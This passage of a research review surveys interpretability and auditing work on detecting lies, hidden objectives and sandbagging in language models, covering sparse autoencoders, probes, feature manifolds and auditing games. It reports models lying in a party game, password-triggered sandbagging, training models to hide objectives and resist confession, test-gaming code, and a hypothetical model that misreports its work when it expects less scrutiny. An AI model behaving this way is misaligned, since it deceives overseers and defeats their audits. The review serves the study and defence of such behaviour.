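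A rate of 0.05 still leaves gaps. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same features from one training run to the next. Nesting may also work less well for deception than for first letters. In the toy calculation, it helps because the parent is in the small dictionary and the child is not. Almost every word has a first letter, so a first-letter latent is useful even in the smallest dictionary. A deception feature might be so rare that it first appears in the largest dictionary, alongside its children, where the usual incentive to absorb remains. A test on labelled kinds of deceit would show whether this happens.

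### Latents labelled "deception" in a game of lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied models as they lied, looking at latents whose automatic labels mentioned deception. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to secret factions. The model reads an invented history of the game, which tells it that it is the Fascist Leader. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know its allegiance. The rules forbid lying, but the winner can pardon the offence, so the model can gain by claiming to be a Liberal.

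All 38 models tested lied at least once, though the rates varied, with Grok 3 lying in only 2 of 10 trials. The models still lied when the factions were renamed Snails and Slugs, so the lying did not depend on the political names.

For Gemma 2, the researchers used published SAEs with automatic labels. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies and in selected examples of deception about insider trading. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions responded reliably.

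DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents whose labels related to deception. With these latents at their lowest setting, the model still said "I am a Snail" when it was the Slugmaster. Raising one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" did not stop the lying either. The steering tool did have some effect, since turning down a banana latent could stop the model from mentioning bananas. But that only requires influencing a few words, while whether "I am a Snail" is a lie depends on the model's assigned role.

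In a separate experiment, they reported that SAE activations could distinguish trades from refusals without the labels. They gave 149 prompts about insider trading to a Llama 70B model and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, found the trade but didn't make it, or refused. Plots of the latents' activity showed separate clusters for trades and refusals, both in an SAE with labels and in one without.

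This is weak evidence that unlabelled latents detect deception, because making an illegal trade is different from lying about it. In the labelled SAE, the latents that differed most between trades and refusals were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and trade-execution code. They could separate the two by responding to the details of placing an order. The game also involved a different task and a different way of reading the latents, so comparing the two results cannot show that the labels caused the failure in the game.

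### Why might the labelled latents have been inactive?

The labels may have been wrong, or they may have accurately described something other than the model's own deception. Karvonen and colleagues describe the usual check on an automatic label, in which a language model uses the label to predict which texts in a new set will activate the latent. The set mixes activating texts with random ones. The label "deception and betrayal" could score well for a latent that responds only to stories about betrayal, because the random texts would seldom contain the other kinds of deception needed to show that the label is too broad.

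Templeton and colleagues had a related problem with Claude 3 Sonnet. They could measure whether a concept was present when its latent was active, but had more trouble measuring whether the latent was active whenever the concept was present. An auditor who takes an inactive latent as evidence that the concept is absent needs the second measurement. It is hardest to make for abstract concepts because it requires a representative sample of texts that contain them.

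A short label can leave out a lot, as their own examples show. The texts that most activated a latent labelled "treacherous turns" included complaints about companies that attract users and then add advertisements. The latent for "biding time" responded to dialogue about revenge. Both labels are reasonable descriptions of the texts, but a model could represent these ideas while reading about other people's schemes, without scheming itself.

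Templeton and colleagues stress the difference between knowing about lies and lying, which matters for false alarms as well as misses. When they asked Claude about itself, the latents that activated included ones for destructive AI, entrapment and ghosts. They warned against inferring malicious goals from this, since the model might use a latent for harmful AI when explaining that it has been trained to be harmless.

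The researchers also asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and Claude claimed that it had. Raising a latent for openness and honesty made it answer accurately. So did raising a latent for internal conflict, which the researchers had noticed because it was active just before the reply. This was one simple prompt, but it suggests that an auditor may do better to check which latents are active during a falsehood than to search the labels for "deception".

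Another possible explanation is that the prompts are unrepresentative. DeLeeuw and colleagues told the model to play ruthlessly and that winning was its only concern. The model may represent a false claim in this setting as a move in a game where everyone expects bluffing, and a latent for deceiving someone need not activate on that. The SAE's training text matters too. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs without any conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, although many of the latents still worked on such conversations. An SAE trained mostly on ordinary text may have good latents for descriptions of lying but poor ones for a model's own lies.

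Absorption could also explain why the deception latents stayed inactive. A latent for hidden-role games might have activated in place of a general deception latent, which would then have missed every lie in the experiment. But several latents with different labels were inactive, and they also missed deception about insider trading, so absorption would have to have occurred in several separate cases. Inaccurate or overly broad labels are a simpler explanation.

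Absorption or a spread-out representation might help explain why steering failed, even if the labels were accurate. Setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing, and turning down one active latent leaves others that contain the same information. Pushing a latent below zero is a stronger intervention, but its effect on the answer depends on whether the model uses that direction to produce it.

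The study is too small to settle any of this. Some models had as few as two trials, and the researchers lost records when a platform closed. In the main text, they report that the latents were inactive in "most" lies but give no rate, and they call their findings preliminary.

For a stronger test, researchers could collect honest and dishonest statements from the same game and train a probe that separates them in new rounds. They could then apply Chanin and colleagues' ablation test to lies on which the latents labelled "deception" were inactive. If a latent labelled "board games" influenced the lie through the part of its direction along the probe, that would be good evidence of absorption. If the "deception" latents responded to fictional liars but to none of the model's own lies, incorrect labels would be the more likely explanation.

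## Could a hidden objective be stored as a curved shape instead of a direction?

Absorption divides one concept between a general latent and a few specific ones. A concept whose values lie along a curve in activation space can be split among many more latents, because each SAE latent has only one direction and may cover only a short stretch of the curve. If a model stored a hidden objective on such a curve, an auditor who examined the latents one by one might see only pieces of the objective.

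### Days of the week on a circle

In several language models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. This circle is a feature manifold, a curved, low-dimensional shape along which a concept's values lie in order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found it by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructed (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). In GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century.

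They then tested whether models use the circle to answer 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers took the activation at the token for the starting day, replaced its position on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of it to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle too but got only 8 right, so finding the circle in a model doesn't prove that the model can use it.

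Engels and colleagues do not count a continuous circle's horizontal and vertical coordinates as two ordinary features. They split a shape into separate features only if some rotation divides it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. The circle meets neither condition. On a unit circle, for example, the vertical coordinate must be 0 when the horizontal one is 1.

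Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, describe an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i).$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds in use, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ places that position in activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The paper offers the formula as a model to reason with and doesn't claim that real networks obey it.

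### Does the curve between the points mean anything?

Bhalla and colleagues looked for manifolds in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "They are {age} years old." Years formed a helix and colours formed a bowl-like surface, while temperatures and ages fell along lines.

To test whether these shapes affect behaviour, they averaged the activations for each value, then moved a prompt's activation in small steps from one average to the next. For temperature, they tracked the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order.

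This is weaker evidence for a continuous scale than it may appear, because a network's output probabilities change continuously whenever its activations do. Intermediate probabilities would therefore appear even if the points between two averages represented nothing. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim examined this problem for weekdays in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). When they moved an activation steadily around the circle at layer 2 of the same model, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The change was smoother at layer 28, close to the output.

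They also looked for something that might occupy the gaps, but neither time of day nor uncertainty between two days did. Time of day was a candidate because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a separate "late–early" direction changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre of the circle, along the spoke for one of the days.

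Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states for weekdays, arranged in a circle. This arrangement may be specific to weekdays, which are themselves discrete. They left colour, which has intermediate values, for later work.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

An SAE can represent a circle of radius 1 with four latents that point right, left, up and down. It needs the opposites because a latent's activity can't be negative. The point at 30 degrees is then 0.87 of "right" plus 0.5 of "up". This is close to what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, in which a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole shape. With 24 latents spaced 15 degrees apart, the SAE can instead tile the circle, with each latent active on just a short arc.

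The sparsity penalty gives training a reason to tile. Suppose $n$ evenly spaced latents reconstruct the circle exactly, using the two nearest to each point. Their combined activity averages

$$\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n},$$

which is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. Each addition helps a little, though the gains soon become tiny.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

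| Outcome | Latents involved | How they occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A small group that covers the whole shape | Active together |
| Shattering (tiling into separate pieces) | Many, each on its own stretch | Exclude one another |
| Dilution | Many, with overlapping and often redundant ranges | A mixture of both |

In an artificial test with 48 known shapes, allowing more active latents moved an SAE from shattering through capture to dilution. Dilution also appeared in SAEs of five designs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Their reconstructions of known manifolds kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupied. For years, some latents responded to a particular last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others followed the decade, so it takes several latents together to identify a year.

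Tiling may also use up latents that could have represented something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about how to share out $N$ latents. They assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it pays to keep adding latents to common shapes, and the number of features that get any latent at all grows only as

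$$D(N)\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, which are within the range of rough estimates, the number of features found grows as the dictionary size to the power 0.7. Doubling the dictionary then adds only about 62% more features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. A rare hidden objective could easily be among the features it missed.

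Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, but their experiments give a good reason to doubt it. When the points on an artificial shape varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension, as in the four-latent solution. Engels and colleagues report that real weekday activations also vary in this way, and suggest that the circle is more like a cone. Very fine tiling should also leave many latents with almost identical directions, but Michaud and colleagues found few of these in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Dilution on the scale that Bhalla and colleagues observed may make a concept hard to read without using up much of a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents.

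### What a linear probe can read from a circle

A linear probe doesn't divide the circle into latents, but it has a limitation of its own. Let the activation be $x=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ and let the weights $w$ point at angle $\varphi$. The score is

$$w\cdot x+b=\lVert w\rVert\cos(\theta-\varphi)+b.$$

When the days of the week are arranged on a circle, a linear probe's score is highest at some angle $\varphi$ and falls off equally on both sides, so a threshold picks out a single arc. The probe can detect the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. But it cannot separate Monday and Thursday from the other days, because any arc that contains both also contains the days between them in one direction or the other. With seven evenly spaced days, the best possible AUROC for that pair is 0.6.

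Opposite arcs are even harder to separate with a single direction. Suppose the deceptive cases are split equally between arcs centred on 0 and 180 degrees, the honest cases are split equally between arcs centred on 90 and 270 degrees, and both arcs in each pair have the same spread. Rotating the circle by 180 degrees leaves both groups unchanged but reverses the sign of $\cos(\theta-\varphi)$. A random deceptive case is therefore as likely to score below a random honest case as above it, so the AUROC is 0.5 for every $w$, even though the groups don't overlap.

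A quadratic probe, which can also use squares and products of the coordinates, solves the problem with

$$x_1^2-x_2^2=\cos 2\theta .$$

This equals 1 at 0 and 180 degrees and −1 at 90 and 270 degrees. A linear probe on SAE latents can also separate these two pairs of arcs. With the four latents above, adding "right" and "left" and subtracting "up" and "down" gives $|x_1|-|x_2|$, which is positive on one pair and negative on the other. Dividing a shape among latents can therefore make it easier to detect with a trained probe, even though each latent becomes harder for a person to interpret.

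The limitation is also less severe in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the representations of the seven days span six dimensions instead of lying in a plane, a linear probe can separate any group of days from the rest. A later layer may also compute a new feature from the position on the circle and represent it along its own direction.

### The worry in its strongest form

Suppose a model has learned to misreport its work, and how much it misreports depends on how closely it expects people to check. Suppose also that the model represents this expectation along a curve, from casual conversation at one end to a formal audit at the other, and that an SAE splits the curve among several latents. One latent might be active on small talk, another on homework, another on code review and another on compliance paperwork. Each label would accurately describe the texts that activate its latent,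 but nobody reading the labels would suspect an objective.

Experiments on single latents might not help, because setting one to zero would affect only its own stretch of the curve and could push the activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues think this is why steering with individual latents is often unreliable, and they say that inspecting latents in isolation can suggest a meaning that isn't there. A second SAE might divide the curve differently. If the misreporting took place on two separate stretches, a linear probe could miss it. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have no labelled examples for training a quadratic probe.

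### Has anyone found an objective stored this way?

No known study has shown that a model stored a deceptive objective on a manifold. The established cases are concepts such as dates, colours, temperatures, ages and places. In Bhalla and colleagues' work, the concepts closest to an auditor's concerns are political bias and the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements, neither of which is a goal.

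*Think Before You Lie* (2026) comes closest to a claim about the shape of deception itself, with its hypothesis that deception occupies narrower regions of activation space than honesty. In its experiments, deceptive answers flipped more easily than honest ones when the researchers paraphrased the question, resampled the answer or added noise to the activations. These results don't show that a hidden objective is stored as a curved shape, because a narrow region need not be curved and the experiments tested the stability of answers rather than how a model stores an objective.

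Counting dimensions doesn't settle whether a hidden objective is stored as a curved shape, because a signal can occupy many dimensions without lying on a curve. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that trained-in dishonesty was close to one-dimensional in two model families but spread across more dimensions in Gemma 2.

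The success of linear probes is more informative. Moustafa and colleagues trained and tested linear probes separately on four kinds of lie in Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The AUROC was 1.00 for two kinds, 0.94 to 0.95 for a third and 0.75 to 0.82 for the fourth. If the honest and deceptive cases had differed only in being on opposite arcs, these scores would have been about 0.5. Probes on SAE latents would also have had an advantage, but they found none on Gemma 2. These results make hidden curvature unlikely for the lies they tested, though not for an objective nobody has identified.

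A goal such as promoting a particular company may also be a poor candidate for a manifold, because it is either present or absent, and the known manifolds mostly represent concepts with many ordered values. But how strongly a model pursues a goal, or when, could still vary along a scale.

### Do more flexible probes help?

Targeted detection can address this worry directly by using a probe that fits a curved boundary. Moustafa and colleagues tried a quadratic probe, whose average AUROC was lower than a linear probe's on Mistral Small (0.42 against 0.47) but higher on Gemma 2 27B (0.54 against 0.49). They also tried reducing the activations to two dimensions, one for truth and one for whether a statement is affirmative or negated. This averaged 0.48 on Mistral and 0.49 on Gemma, almost the same as the linear probe. All these probes were tested on different kinds of lie from those they were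 trained on, so their poor scores are weak evidence about curvature. A flexible probe may also learn more of the quirks of its training data.

*Telling FIBS* offers a better comparison of linear probes and small neural networks, because it trained both on the same large data set and had them read the same tokens. It used them to detect AI agents secretly pursuing a side task. On most of the larger models, the linear probes, the small networks and two more elaborate designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the linear probe reached 0.89 and the small network 0.94. The elaborate probes reached 0.98, but they read many more tokens, which could explain their lead.

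Probes from the same project also distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of eight model organisms. But the researchers had to ask each model about a specific goal, so an auditor would already need to have an objective in mind to use this test.

### Putting the pieces back together

In an open-ended audit, the auditor would have to work out which latents belong to the same shape without knowing what the shape represents. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, which was enough to find the weekday circle. This method can fail when latents from the same shape point in very different directions. On a circle with one latent per day, the cosine similarity is 0.62 between neighbouring days but −0.90 between Monday and Thursday. The latents that capture a shape may also be perpendicular to each other.

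Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together and which exclude one another. They set $s_i=1$ when latent $i$ is active and $s_i=-1$ when it is not, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active in general. $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ occur together more often than the rest of the model would predict, and negative if they do so less often. Strong values of either sign suggest that two latents belong to the same shape, since a captured shape produces positive values and a shattered one produces negative values.

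They compared this method with four others on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity of direction failed to separate them. The test was easy because the researchers had used labels to choose the latents.

Bhalla and colleagues ran the Ising method on an SAE without labels, and it recovered the shapes for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found the shape for measurement uncertainty, which nobody had specified in advance. That is the most encouraging result here for an open-ended audit, but they describe this kind of recovery as unreliable because latents with mixed roles blur the pattern.

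Rare latents are another problem. Two unrelated latents that are each active on one token in 100,000 would coincide about once in 10 billion tokens. Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens, where the expected number of coincidences is 0.05. Never seeing the two together would therefore be no evidence that they exclude each other. Overlapping latents would be easier to find, since even a few coincidences would stand out. An auditor could also collect more text on the relevant theme, but would first have to guess the theme.

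### Could a canonical basis consist of shapes?

A canonical basis cannot consist only of single directions if some features are manifolds that cannot be divided into simpler features. For a circle, any pair of perpendicular axes in its plane works as well as any other, so no pair is canonical. But the plane and the circle stay the same whichever axes one chooses, so a canonical list of features could include them together as one entry.

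Engels and colleagues suggest that an activation is a sum of a few low-dimensional features that can't be divided further, each in its own subspace and nearly perpendicular to the others. An ordinary direction is a one-dimensional feature. A list of such features could in principle be unique, complete and atomic.

Nobody has shown that a real model stores a hidden objective as a curved shape. Engels and colleagues had to relax their definition to allow features to be partly divisible, and they don't know why they found so few interpretable shapes. Even the weekday circle is in doubt. If Gupta and colleagues are right, it may be closer to seven ordinary directions, with the distance along each one indicating confidence. The helix of years may also be a combination of last digit and decade rather than a single feature.

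Even a correctly labelled shape might not reveal an objective. In the example of the model that misreports its work, the right label for the whole curve would be "how closely people are likely to check", which doesn't indicate misreporting.

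## What happened when auditors looked for objectives they had not been told about?

An auditor can find a model's objective without knowing how the model stores it. In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. Much of the evidence on open-ended audits comes from these games, which also let researchers compare SAEs and probes with simpler methods, such as talking to the model.

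### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a language model whose hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal doing so. During training, people rate some of a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has biases that people don't share, the language model can learn to exploit them.

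*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and repeats it, with some changes, on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers first trained the model on fictional documents about 52 biases that Oxford researchers had supposedly discovered in reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to answers with needless decimal places, film recommendations, or chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit all but five of these biases in its own answers. The model began to exploit those five more often too, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

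Finally, they trained the model to resist questioning. One of the invented biases was a strong dislike of answers that blame a model's behaviour on flaws in its training, so hiding the objective was part of pursuing it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the objective. Four teams are too few to rank the tools they used, but there are some figures on individual techniques.

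The model had learned to keep its secret when speaking as the assistant, so two of these techniques had it write something else. Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message or continue a text that described the assistant from the outside. The first technique revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. These rates are far too low for a detector, but an auditor looking for a hypothesis may need only one good hint. If samples are independent, 100 from the first technique have a 70% chance of containing one, and 20 from the second have a 91% chance. In the replication, both techniques almost stopped working after the training against confession, so an auditor can't rely on them.

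The SAE in the original game was trained on data that included the invented documents, so it could have learned a latent for the idea the auditors were looking for. Many auditors would lack that advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues instead tried a general-purpose SAE for Llama. They ran the model on prompts from its training data, added up each latent's activity at the start of the assistant's turn, and inspected the 20 latents with the highest totals.

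One of them, latent 30277, was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, used needless decimals, recommended films or told users to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. An auditor who noticed this could have linked habits that otherwise seem unrelated.

But the researchers already knew the objective when they picked this latent. In the original Llama model, it responded mainly to text about chemistry and technology, and sometimes to text about machine learning. An auditor who read only a label based on that model would probably have ignored it. The researchers are unsure whether it would have helped a team find the objective.

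### The sandbagging game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A model sandbags if it conceals its abilities during an evaluation. The auditors knew to look for sandbagging, so the audit was not fully open-ended. But they did not know which of the five models sandbagged, on which tests or how, and they had no labelled examples from those models.

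The researchers who built the models, called the red team, could also give honest models odd habits to mislead the auditors. The auditors worked for 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, and then for another 80 with training allowed. This table shows how likely they thought it was that each model sandbagged:

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
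| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

At first, the auditors classified only Oak correctly and declared Cedar the only model fit for deployment. By the end, they classified Cedar and Maple correctly but got Oak wrong.

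Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained a password. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it gave the correct answer, 11, with the password and 8 without it. Its mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model, and the auditors found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Oak's trigger was even less conspicuous. The model underperformed when the description of its tools was indented by the usual four spaces, but not when it was indented by two.

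The auditors also used deception probes, which they trained much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had. The probes detected Cedar's sandbagging, which reading transcripts had not revealed. They gave Cedar high scores across many tests, compared with both ordinary chat and the small reference model. After the game, the researchers confirmed that these scores fell when they supplied the password, even after allowing for whether the answers were correct.

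But the auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on their scores. They had checked that the scores rose when they told a model to sandbag, but they still couldn't tell what the probes were detecting. The probes also gave false alarms. The red team had taught Baobab and Oak to use double negatives and repeat multiple-choice options because it had seen such habits set off deception probes in other models. The auditors could see these phrases raising the scores but had no way to correct for them. Maple's scores also looked high when compared with a small set of conversations, but the difference disappeared with a larger set.

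The probes failed on Oak, scoring no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. The auditors knew to disregard them because the scores had not risen when they told Oak to sandbag. The rules did not let the red team train its models directly against probes, so a determined developer could probably have made the audit harder.

After the game, the researchers tried a published SAE on the two sandbaggers. Some of the most active latents had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have made an auditor suspicious. But on the same tests, the most active latent in the original Llama model had a label about explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model had refused nothing. An auditor who trusted labels could easily have accused this honest model. Another latent, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect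 information", was more active in Cedar during tests than during chat. But its activity was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging, and it wasn't among the top latents an auditor would have inspected. The researchers still disagreed about whether an SAE would have helped.

The auditors' most effective method was to train a model on one correct answer to a test question and check how much its performance on that test improved, which did not involve reading activations. They did this with every model except Yew, which they had no time for. Cedar improved a lot, so they changed their minds about it. Training Oak this way on the hacking challenges would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points, but they ran out of time to try it. The method raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 points on difficult science questions, so the auditors kept suspecting it.

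### AuditBench

Auditing games with human auditors are expensive, and auditors who have learned the answer can't play again. AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor, so researchers can repeat the same audit with different tools. Its main set of 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, covers 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, some models favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

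Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour.

They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. Both started with conversations in which a model had confessed, and a language model rewrote the replies to remove the confession. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also penalised the original confessions. In a March 2026 version of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on conversations initially confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. KTO reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

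The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and it had one additional tool in all but the baseline runs. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. Every tool had 896 runs, 16 for each target.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
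|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing user messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the agent has begun, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without it, the same techniques succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, about the same as chat alone.

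Tools that read or changed activations did worse than these. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target, as did the logit lens, which translates activations partway through the network into the words they would predict. Among the best of this group were activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a steering vector made by contrasting the beginnings of confessions with those of ordinary replies.

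The effect of these tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained on documents and then taught by imitation not to confess, the five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The hardest targets had learned their behaviour from conversations and then been trained with KTO. Across all tools, the agent succeeded on 22.2% of runs with these models, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

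SAEs made a large difference in one case. The target model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw latents about AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems, questioned the model on those subjects, and succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the tools with generated prompts. The researchers chose this case because the SAE had helped, so it is weak evidence of how often SAEs help, but it does show that a list of latents can suggest a hypothesis the auditor would otherwise have missed.

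By contrast, none of the tools that used activations helped with the model that was always positive to Anthropic researchers. But when the agent had the target write user messages, the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on targets that had learned by imitation not to confess.

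AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every target has a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses. In the sandbagging game, where three of the five models were honest, false alarms accounted for most of the auditors' mistakes. A developer who used an agent like AuditBench's on a new model would have to check up to ten guesses, all of which could be wrong.

### Why good evidence often failed to help

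Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether their output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results.

The agent did not try text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available without a helper. When the agent could write the start of the target model's reply, it often wrote something the target would have said anyway, which revealed nothing new.

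Sometimes the tool distracted the agent. Honesty steering often made models falsely confess to misbehaviour, and the agent spent its time investigating these confessions. Petri's reports were also distracting, because its standard scenarios mostly involved opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half used their questions to test ideas from the reports, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. In 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, the agent discovered that the target withheld information from users who might harm animals. With Petri's reports, it discovered this in only 37.

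Relevant evidence did not always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One target wrote code that only returned the expected answers to the given tests and presented it as a complete solution. The SAE found a closely related latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking whether the solutions were real. The latent indicated only the subject, so the agent still had to guess what the model was doing wrong.

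A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, which is a small model, might close some of this gap. The researchers expect that how a tool presents its output will matter less as agents improve. But agents would still need to decide which of many true facts about a model deserve attention.

### Are SAEs better at discovering unknown concepts?

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that critics have mostly judged SAEs by the wrong tasks. They cite a comparison on 113 data sets in which classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained on raw activations. Prompting a model also worked better than steering it with an SAE. In both tasks, the researcher already knows which concept to look for or produce. They argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts the researcher doesn't already know.

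One of its examples is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, including asking a language model directly. Some latents may be unreliable, but this does little harm because researchers can test each hypothesis on the headlines. It does much more damage in a detector, where nobody checks individual decisions.

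If SAEs are better at discovery than at detection, they should be well suited to open-ended audits. The AuditBench results are disappointing in this respect, but they do not refute the premise, because AuditBench did not compare discovery with detection.

Auditing is also harder than studying headlines, because click counts show which latents matter for headlines, while an auditor has no such measure for an unknown objective. AuditBench's SAE tool ran each target on 50 generic prompts, collected the most active latents and filtered out those that seemed incoherent or concerned only with syntax. Activity and coherence are poor proxies for relevance to the objective, since the latents relevant to a behaviour that appears only in particular situations may not activate on generic prompts.

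Comparing a model with an earlier version could help fill this gap. *Position* describes work that used SAEs to find differences between two versions of a model, one of which was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. An auditor could look for latents whose activity changed during training. The AuditBench tool did not make this comparison, and the sandbagging game's rules prohibited it in order to imitate an audit in which the original model is unavailable.

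The paper's argument also underestimates the alternatives to SAEs in audits. It contrasts SAEs, which can usefully list concepts without being told what to look for, with methods such as logistic regression, which cannot. But activation oracles and generated prompts can also suggest unknown concepts in words, and they were more successful than the SAE in the AI regulation case.

SAEs may not help much with checking a hypothesis either. In a related experiment, Anthropic showed AI agents a transcript and asked them whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into text and back. None of them did better than an agent that saw only the transcript. An auditor can test this kind of claim directly by changing the prompt and seeing what the model does.

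### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to earlier work in which training on a narrow topic changed a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations. An objective that emerged gradually during ordinary training might affect many parts of the model and leave no such trace.

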